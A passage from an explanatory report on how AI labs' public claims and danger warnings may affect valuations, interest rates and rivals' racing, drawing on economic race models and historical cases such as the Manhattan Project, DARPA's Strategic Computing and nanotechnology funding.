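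A crash might not undo the investment either. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which temporary optimism raises valuations and pays for new capital. If the optimism fades early, the economy returns to where it began. If it lasts until the capital stock passes a threshold, prices can fall afterwards but the capital stays, and the economy continues on a richer path with higher wages. If the same holds for the labs, exaggerated claims could have a permanent effect on compute even if investors later rejected them, as long as the threshold had already been passed.

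### The interest-rate argument

The discount rate for any share starts from the interest rate on safe loans, which beliefs about AI could also change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether people expect it to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be either far richer or dead in ten years has little reason to save today. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

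The simplest version is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

This time *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The symbol ρ combines people's impatience with the yearly risk of extinction, and σ measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, which is close to what rich countries are used to. Growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

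In the January 2023 blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They have some evidence that real rates rise with expected growth. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected yearly growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. But growth expectations explained only about a quarter of the variation in real rates, and no country in the data expected yearly growth anywhere near 30%.

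Higher profits would raise share prices, but higher interest rates would lower them. Take a company whose dividends grow as fast as the economy. Its shares sell for about 1/(*r* − *g*) times the dividend. If ρ is 1% and σ is 0.5, growth of 2% makes the interest rate 5% and the multiple 33. Growth of 4% makes the rate 9% and the multiple only 20, so news of faster growth lowers the share price. If σ is above 1, faster growth raises the share price instead, and economists disagree about which case is realistic. (Chow and colleagues state the condition backwards in one sentence, though their example has it right.) A lab whose profits grew much faster than the economy could see its share price rise in either case.

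The effect of a lab's claims on its valuation therefore depends on who believes them. If they convince only the investors bidding for its shares, expected profits rise and interest rates don't change. If they convince everyone, interest rates should rise too, offsetting some of the gain. In an extreme case, a rise in the discount rate from 10% to 15% would remove about 60% of the value Peterson assigns to cash flows after year ten. Belief in AGI may therefore raise a lab's valuation most while it is still a minority view.

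Several economists doubt that rates would rise so much, or at all. Their main objection is that average growth is a poor guide to how savers fare if most people don't share in it. Caleb Maresca of New York University describes such an economy in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so low interest rates would not necessarily mean high share prices.

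That is nearly the reverse of Chen's result, and the difference probably depends on who owns the shares. If workers threatened by AI buy them as insurance, their price will be high. But if people who are already rich keep them, the shares pay most when their owners need the money least, so those owners will hold the risk only for a high return.

Maresca had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). According to the financial newsletter publisher Blockworks, Maresca argues that people who expect machines to do most of the work will rush to buy a stake in them beforehand, which pushes rates up.

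Uncertainty can also keep interest rates low even when expected growth is high, because people who expect to be richer on average but fear a bad outcome save as a precaution. In 2026 Wachter and Wachter used a model based on AI investment data to infer that such spending implies long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss among other movements in rates.

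An investor who is sure that extinction or universal abundance is coming can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other people come to agree while money is still useful. One person's beliefs, even a billionaire's, have little effect on the world's supply of savings, so bond prices may reflect what millions of ordinary savers expect more than what the few investors who finance the labs believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find that US government bond yields have tended to fall around major model releases, so the simple form of the interest-rate argument cannot be the whole explanation.

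## Models of races: when a warning makes a rival speed up

Game theorists study how rivals might react to a lab's claims by giving each lab a goal and looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no lab would want to change on its own. The results below follow from assumptions and chosen numbers, not from estimates based on data about real labs. The models also leave out investors, so they cover how a claim might affect rivals' speed but not whether it raises money.

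### Why close races are dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

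Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/*e* (or to 1, if Δ/*e* is larger). With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 results in a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 in a 70% chance.

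More information usually raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows nothing has little reason to skimp on safety, because a small cut probably won't change who wins but will make any victory more dangerous. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader much more reason to skimp.

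In this model, teams that know no one's capabilities, not even their own, are never less safe than teams that know more, but the ranking of the other two cases can change. When enmity is low and skimping on safety matters more than skill, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that revealing capabilities can make rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close.

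The value of *e* depends partly on how much of the prize goes to the winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity would halve, and a leader 0.3 ahead would raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. The same formula implies that a lab could make the race more dangerous by convincing its rivals that the first to reach AGI will take everything, even if it revealed nothing about its own progress.

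The model's simplifications limit how well it applies to public claims. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to an announcement. Teams also don't decide what to disclose, and whatever they learn about each other's capabilities is true. A danger warning differs from this information because a lab chooses whether to issue it and doesn't say in it who is ahead.

### A warning with two audiences

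*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how one lab's safety warning can affect a competitor's schedule. Lab A tests its AI and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, which it can publish or withhold but can't fabricate. If it publishes, outside defenders act on the warning, for example by patching vulnerable software. This makes an accident less likely, which benefits A because an accident would hurt it too. Lab B, a competitor, also reads the warning and decides whether to start its next push for more capable AI on schedule or earlier.

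The warning gives B a reason to be careful, because an accident would hurt B too. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also a sign that A may have reached an important technical milestone. If it has, B gains more from moving early, as long as a lab that catches up can still enter the market. B speeds up when it thinks A is likely enough to be ahead that the commercial gain outweighs the added risk.

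B's pursuit hurts A more if A really is ahead, because A has a lead to lose. Advanced labs therefore stay silent more often than other labs with the same evidence. B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than the same finding from a lab that had to publish it.

The table defines the quantities in the model and gives them illustrative values for a worked example. The values are not Ding's.

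| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of dangerous findings that come from advanced labs | 0.6 |
| *u* | B's belief that A is ahead at which speeding up just breaks even | 0.4 |
| *K*ₕ | Loss to A from pursuit if A is advanced | 4 |
| *K*ₗ | Loss to A from pursuit if A isn't advanced | 2 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning (any cost from 0 to *C* is equally likely) | 10 |
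| *b* | Benefit to A from publishing | 2.8 or 4.2 |

If *q* is no higher than *u*, a warning never causes pursuit. Here *q* is higher. If B ignored every warning, advanced labs would report as freely as the others, so 60% of warnings would come from labs that were ahead and B would do better to pursue. If B pursued after every warning, then at *b* = 2.8 no advanced lab would ever report, because pursuit would cost it 4. All warnings would come from labs that weren't ahead, and pursuing them would be a waste. In equilibrium, B pursues just often enough to leave it indifferent, with probability *x* = *b*/*b*†, where

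*b*† = *K*ₕ + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*ₕ − *K*ₗ)/(*q* − *u*) = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 5.6

Once *b* reaches *b*†, pursuit is certain. Below *b*†, an advanced lab publishes a fraction (*b* − *K*ₕ*x*)/*C* of its dangerous findings, and any other lab publishes a fraction (*b* − *K*ₗ*x*)/*C* of its own.

| | *b* = 2.8 | *b* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that trigger pursuit | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that advanced labs publish | 8% | 12% |
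| Dangerous findings that other labs publish | 18% | 27% |
| Dangerous findings published overall | 12% | 18% |
| B's belief, after a warning, that A is ahead | 40% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings that end in pursuit | 6% | 13.5% |

Raising the benefit by half, perhaps with a government subsidy for reporting, increases the number of warnings by half and more than doubles the amount of pursuit. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the mix of labs issuing them stays the same. The belief stays at exactly 40% because B has a single break-even point. If there were many possible rivals with different costs of speeding up, the belief would rise a little, but pursuit would still increase.

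### When warnings still make accidents less likely

A warning lowers the chance of an accident through the defenders' work and raises it if it triggers pursuit. In Ding's numerical illustration, the first effect is 3 percentage points and the second is 4, so warnings help on balance if fewer than 75% of them trigger pursuit. With these figures, the average warning in the worked example lowers the chance by one point at *b* = 2.8 and has no net effect at *b* = 4.2. If a law in the example forced labs to publish every dangerous finding, B would know that 60% of the findings came from advanced labs and would always pursue, so each warning would raise the chance of an accident by one point.

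If A's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk. Publishing takes resources and may shrink A's lead, so A would publish only if the defenders' work reduced the risk by more than B's pursuit increased it. This holds only if A faces the same accident as everyone else. It fails if, for instance, the patch protects A's customers while B's haste endangers other people.

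It also fails if A has some other reason to publish. A small subsidy can still be useful, because a lab that would suffer little of the harm from an accident warns too rarely. In Ding's illustration, the best subsidy roughly doubles the reduction in accident risk, but a large one raises the risk instead. Publicity can also reward a lab for publishing, and so could a higher valuation, though Ding doesn't model investors. If the criti-hype hypothesis is right and investors pay more for a lab that issues alarming warnings, the lab might publish even when rivals' pursuit would do more harm than the defenders would do good.

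A confidential channel to the defenders reduces pursuit without discouraging labs from reporting. Suppose a private report gives A a benefit of 3.8 instead of 4.2 because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced lab that reports privately then gives up 0.4 to avoid any risk of losing 4, which is worthwhile if B pursues more than 10% of public warnings. But if B pursued more than 10%, every advanced lab would report privately, and B would have no reason to pursue public warnings. Pursuit therefore falls from 75% of public warnings to 10%, and the share of dangerous findings that labs report, publicly or privately, rises from 18% to 39%. These gains depend on the channel never leaking to B.

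The warnings in Ding's model contain verified evidence of a hazard and nothing about performance, whereas real announcements often include both, as Anthropic's did for Claude Mythos in April 2026. A rival that can read benchmark scores doesn't need to infer progress from the danger. A chief executive's general remark that AI could end in catastrophe contains no new evidence, so it gives defenders nothing to patch and rivals little reason to revise their view of the lab's progress. The model applies best to specific, documented warnings, which are also the most useful for safety.

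### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of it would make B less willing to invest, so advanced labs would be keen to disclose their lead rather than reluctant. A lead can also be insurmountable in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader who is ahead by at least *e* can take every precaution and still win. The idea that disclosure can discourage rivals is an old one in the economics of research. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists driving out risk-averse competitors among the motives that earlier theorists gave for disclosing results.

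When a lab announces a milestone, rivals can learn both that the goal is achievable and that someone else is closer to it. A rival that doubted whether AGI was possible might speed up in response to the first and slow down in response to the second. The response also depends on how hostile the rival is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competing countries and finds that a laggard that is either not very capable or only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind may cut corners on safety.

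People who fall behind in a race may be harder to discourage than the theory suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants in a simulated race developed less safely when they fell behind. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decision to start a training run, but the result is a reason not to assume that a lab can calm a race by announcing a large lead.

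### When labs would stop, and what secrecy does

Competing firms that care only about profit may still stop if they could lose everything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. As long as either is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2%. If the chance of disaster in that month is 1%, the firm continues. Once the chance reaches 2%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

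If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both also go at least as far as a monopolist would. The stopping point is not necessarily safe for the public, since the firms weigh only their own profits against the disaster. The result also assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger.

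If news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing for a single period carries a 63% chance of disaster, and this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 periods, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping.

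Distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is limited, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can hurt, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof before stopping itself. With the paper's numbers and an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. With faster news, that agreement fails, and stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the delay falls to about half a period.

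In that model, firms may not see a rival's decision to stop. A sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is about hidden progress, and its labs can slow down and speed up again. A shared safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced lab is above it. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a year of full-speed work raises a lab's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, that the threshold rises half as fast as a racing lab advances, and that labs discount future profits at 15% a year. If the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is less than 5%, the labs can't sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, pacing and racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium,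 but unconditional racing is not.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range, where the fear of setting off a race keeps each lab from speeding up. If labs see a rival's model only when it is deployed, a lab can race in secret throughout the lag between building a model and releasing it, then keep its lead after the rival finds out. A six-month lag gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In this example, pacing lasts only if the lag is at most about two years at a yearly risk of 6%, or about five months at 5.2%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could effectively shorten the lag by reporting on internal models.

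This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found secrecy safer. The results differ mostly because their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a team takes. In the newer model, labs choose repeatedly and can use the same information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Real labs also choose repeatedly, so the newer model fits them better, but only if they are willing to slow down in response to what they see. On this view, a public call to slow down does little by itself, because rivals need evidence that the caller has slowed.

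### How much speed the contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common speed limit. In the model, three labs compete during the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time, but each lab has two reasons to hurry that the industry as a whole does not. It considers only its own third of the loss it risks by going faster, and going faster improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

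| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

Gan measures each lab's incentive by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the lab accepts it:

required reduction = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ the advantage from arriving a month earlier (7.5%), and π the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three labs this comes to about 8.3% a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points. Under a rule that applied to all the labs, 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

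Removing the contest between labs closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own speed adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much relative weight, which multiplies the effect of the contest. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

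Gan assumed the 18 months rather than predicting them, and took both that figure and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this split. The contest's large role therefore mainly shows that discounting and the uncounted danger are too weak to explain the assumed speed.

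Public claims could enter the model through the size of the prize. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value and κ stays the same, the race takes about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If the prize is three quarters, the race takes less than 15 months and the chance is 81%. Talk of a winner-take-all AGI could therefore speed up a race without raising any money, if the labs' leaders believed it. The model leaves out the effect of funding on capability, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months however much the labs raise.

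A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. When one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which has labs audit safety but doesn't limit their speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Even without a speed limit, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Delayed or partial publication would restore some of the competition.

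## Historical cases: when promises and warnings moved money

Older technologies can help show whether public claims bring in money, because the sums are on record and we know how the projects turned out. In most cases, though, something else could also explain the money, such as a war, a defense build-up or a product that worked.

### Railway forecasts and ".com" names

Anyone who wanted to build a railway in Britain in the 1840s had to give Parliament an estimate of what it would cost and earn, and promoters used the same kind of figures to sell shares. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) compares these forecasts with the results. Promoters typically promised that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more than that, and most seem to have taken in between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile.

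His totals for the whole industry give a similar result. The network grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850. Multiplying its length in each year by that year's average cost and revenue per mile gives a cost of about £153 million for the extra 4,381 miles and an increase of about £6.4 million in annual revenue. That increase is 4% of the cost, before paying for coal or staff, whereas the promoters' figures implied 10%. The main index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

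As a share of the economy, railway construction spending was equivalent to $4–5 trillion in the United States today. Odlyzko finds that nearly all of the money came from individual investors, among them Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Promoters paid for some of the publicity that reached these investors. In the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen railway papers, two of them daily. John Robertson, who edited one of the most respected, later sued a promoter for an unpaid £12.50 fee for a favorable story, which the paper had printed as its own reporting. But Odlyzko thinks fraud did much less damage than forecasts that were simply too optimistic.

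Economists disagree about whether the forecasts fooled anyone. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors ignored trustworthy figures showing there would be too little demand. Other research finds that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the period, with no bubble. By 1845, investors had also seen earlier optimistic promises pay off. The railway mania of the 1830s was just as speculative, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that it made money for its investors. In that decade a pamphleteer named Richard Cort had claimed to prove from the companies' own accounts that railways were financial failures, but he was wrong.

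A new company name contains almost no information about the business, so it is a better test than a railway forecast of whether words alone can raise a valuation. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. Over the ten days surrounding the announcement, their shares gained an average of 74% more than would have been expected without it. Companies that did little or no business on the internet gained about as much as real internet companies, and the gains showed no sign of fading in the months the study tracked.

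Rau says in *Name Changes* that academics had regarded name changes as "essentially cosmetic". But a new name can announce a new line of business, and other researchers found larger gains when the change came with real investment in the internet. Many of the 95 companies were also small and thinly traded, so a modest number of excited buyers could move their prices a lot. The study didn't examine whether the companies raised cash by selling new shares at the higher prices.

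The effect also depended on the mood of the market. After internet shares crashed in 2000, Cooper, Rau and colleagues found that shares rose when companies dropped their internet names. If the same holds for AI, a lab's claims would help it most when investors are already keen on AI, and could hurt it when they aren't.

Telecommunications companies made bolder, factual claims in the same boom. Executives at WorldCom, which owned a large part of the internet's cabling, repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a twelvefold increase each year. By the late 1990s, traffic was only about doubling annually. Skeptics said so at the time, with little effect on share prices. The case gives reason to doubt that investors will check an industry's claims about its own growth.

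### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In October 1981, Japan announced a national project to build what *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) called "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". Two years later, the US Congress approved a large AI program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs how the agency made the case for it.

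Much of the alarm in Congress came from a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, in which the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence. Feigenbaum, whose own research DARPA had long funded, repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA as part of the response. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but Congress believed him. In April 1983 a senior House staff member told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should ask for much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

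Cooper and his colleague Robert Kahn had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, but they used the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. President Reagan signed the funding into law on December 8, 1983.

In its plan *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA asked for $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years and estimated a total of about $600 million over five. It promised self-driving vehicles, a computerized assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The full program was supposed to cost $1 billion over ten years, more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades.

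This is one of the clearest historical examples of a rival's announcement leading to funding, even though the people requesting the money didn't believe the rival was ahead. It is harder to say how much Japan mattered, because Reagan was already expanding the defense budget and DARPA had a good reputation in Congress. But Roland and Shiman judge that the argument about Japan did more than any other to win Congress's support for the program. Private companies also reacted. A group of American electronics firms set up a joint research company in January 1983, and by 1985 it had 21 members and an annual budget of nearly $70 million.

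A warning about the program itself also seems to have helped it. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group worried about nuclear war, said that DARPA was building "killer robots". Roland and Shiman write that this opposition made the program more credible in the Pentagon, because officers also expected war machines and wanted them. This is an example of Vinsel's criti-hype influencing a buyer. The critics did more than repeat DARPA's claims, however. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's founders, complained that AI had been "full of false promises and hype" and argued that computers were too unreliable to trust with weapons. The officers seem to have believed that the machines would be powerful and discounted the warning that they would be unreliable.

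Neither country got what it had been promised. Japan ended its project in the early 1990s without a commercial success, and by then DARPA had shifted its focus from thinking machines to faster computers. One participant at a 1985 conference had judged the American program by its funding: "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

### The bomb: a famous letter and a slow start

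People often cite the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 as the warning that started the American atomic bomb project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe, initiated the letter. He had already had trouble raising money by sharing his fears. When he needed radium for an experiment that year, his wealthy friends asked how sure he was that it would work, and he eventually borrowed $2,000 from an inventor who was not especially rich.

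Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. But Einstein asked for very little. He suggested that someone the president trusted might approach private donors for funds, "if such funds be required". Szilard and his friends mainly wanted official recognition, which they hoped would persuade the donors.

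The official history by the physicist Henry Smyth (the source here for the sums up to 1941) records how slowly the government paid.

| Date | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | A Columbia University physicist arranges a meeting with the Navy | None |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt receives the letter and appoints a committee | None |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy pay for materials | $6,000 |
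| November 1940 | Columbia gets a research contract | $40,000 |
| July 1941 | A review recommends more work | $267,000 approved |
| November 1941 | Sixteen projects are under way | About $300,000 in all |
| End of 1945 | The US has built and used atomic bombs | $1.89 billion in all |

Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that by November 1941 the government had approved several million dollars for a single radar laboratory. The hesitation over uranium came partly from fear of looking foolish. When physicists discussed spending about half a million dollars in 1940, the committee's chairman worried that Congress might investigate if a chain reaction turned out to be impossible.

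The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference. By early 1941, Roosevelt's committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. Britain's MAUD committee was more optimistic and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood its conclusion. That persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran US war research, and he took the work away from Roosevelt's committee. Bush's staff announced the reorganization just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the attack did not prompt the decision to expand, although the war surely made the later billions in funding easier to get.

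The United States spent $6,000 in the months after Einstein warned the president that a bomb might be possible, and nearly $2 billion (Brookings, *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*) after experts concluded that they could build one. If AI investors behave similarly, a working model should attract far more investment than an alarming essay. Einstein's fame did get him the president's attention, whereas the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* notes that the Army and Navy had earlier offered scientists no funding.

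The fear of Germany was sincere, unlike Cooper's fear of Japan, but exaggerated. In 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and the Americans didn't find this out until late in the war.

The physicists also tried to slow their rivals down. In the spring of 1939, Szilard's group asked American, British and French scientists to stop publishing research on fission. The leading Americans and British agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, and publication continued for about another year. His refusal was enough to defeat the agreement, much as a single lab that keeps racing undermines the restraint of others in Gan's model. A second attempt in 1940 covered only American journals and worked well, even though it was voluntary.

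### Warnings that accompanied a boom

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Nanotechnology means building materials and devices from structures roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter in size. Federal spending on it rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004. These facts alone might suggest that the warning promoted the technology.

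Joy's warning could not have prompted the National Nanotechnology Initiative, because President Clinton announced it in January 2000 and Joy's essay came out in April. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, attributes the funding to optimistic promises. Science managers predicted a market worth $1 trillion by 2015 and two million jobs, when the main products were stain-resistant trousers and better cosmetics. The White House officials Lane and Kalil also gave more ordinary reasons, including training young scientists and supporting research too long-term for companies.

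Eric Drexler, an earlier figure, fits the criti-hype idea a little better. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny machines that could assemble almost anything, and the risks they would bring. McCray credits Drexler with getting politicians interested, and in 1992 Senator Al Gore invited him to testify. But at the hearing Drexler talked about cleaner manufacturing and a higher standard of living. In the mid-1990s, the officials who wanted a national program tried to rid the field of its wilder claims because they thought a sober case would win more money. They still predicted a trillion-dollar market, but they evidently didn't expect talk of runaway machines to help.

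Joy's warning didn't stop the funding either. On May 5, 2000, he gave a talk at the National Science Foundation, which led the nanotechnology effort. DARPA co-sponsored the talk. According to Jackson (2000), *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*, he said, "I won't work on nanotechnology." The program did set aside money to study the technology's effects on society. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* says the planners had wanted this from the start, partly because similar research seemed to have calmed public worries about the Human Genome Project. No major new law on nanotechnology's risks followed.

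Biologists had made a much greater sacrifice in the 1970s, when they issued a warning that would delay their own work. They had learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that it could create dangerous microbes. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the US government turned these into rules for the research it funded.

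The biotechnology company Genentech had started two months earlier. It went public in October 1980 at $35 a share, raising $35 million, and the shares briefly traded above $80 on the first day. Asilomar may have helped by making the technique famous. But between the meeting and the sale, Genentech and its partners got bacteria to produce human insulin, the government loosened its rules, and the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms. Any of these gave investors a better reason to buy than the publicity did. Asilomar is more useful as evidence against the common fear that a public pause and years of regulation will keep capital away from a field.

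### Warnings that drove money away

Nuclear power is the usual example of a danger that ended investment. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators responded with new requirements that made plants already under construction slower and more expensive to finish, and American utilities have ordered very few reactors since.

Most of the collapse in orders happened before the accident at Three Mile Island, though. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, the peak year, and later canceled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large plants hard to finance. Roland and Shiman say Americans turned against nuclear power because it was "more dangerous and more costly than advertised", but the danger and the cost are hard to separate because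 safety rules made plants more expensive. An accident is also much stronger evidence of danger than a warning is.

Genetically modified crops in Europe are a better test, because the warnings came without a comparable disaster. In 1998 and 1999 campaigners and a few scientists said that the crops could harm health or the environment. Supermarkets began removing the crops from their own-brand products, and the European Union stopped approving new varieties until 2004. In May 1999 analysts at Deutsche Bank published a note titled *GMOs Are Dead*, which advised clients to avoid companies that depended on the crops. The analysts could give this advice without thinking the crops were unsafe, because shoppers and governments might reject them anyway.

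Europe lost investment, but investment continued elsewhere. Farmers in North and South America planted more of the crops every year, and in 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. A warning that scared investors away from Europe therefore did little to slow the technology's development worldwide.

### Who was paying, and what they wanted

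| Case | Who gave the warning | Did danger imply usefulness to those paying? | Feared rival | Regulation | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Physicists seeking support | Yes | Germany | Secrecy and state control | Little for two years, then $1.89 billion |
| Strategic Computing | Outside critics | Yes, to officers | Japan | None aimed at it | $1 billion planned |
| Nanotechnology | An executive in another field | Partly | Foreign industry | Little that was new | $270 million a year to $961 million |
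| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | Partly | Little sign of one | Strict, then relaxed | A boom five years later |
| Nuclear power | The accident itself | No | Little sign of one | Much stricter | Orders stayed near zero |
| Modified crops in Europe | Campaigners and some scientists | No | Little sign of one | Approvals stopped | Moved elsewhere |

Dangerous technologies seem to have attracted money when funders wanted the dangerous ability for themselves. An army wants an explosive that can destroy a port, but a utility doesn't benefit from a reactor's potential to melt down, and a shopper doesn't benefit from a crop's potential to harm butterflies. Most warnings about AI fall between these cases, since some buyers might want a model that can break into computers but none would want one that leaks their data.

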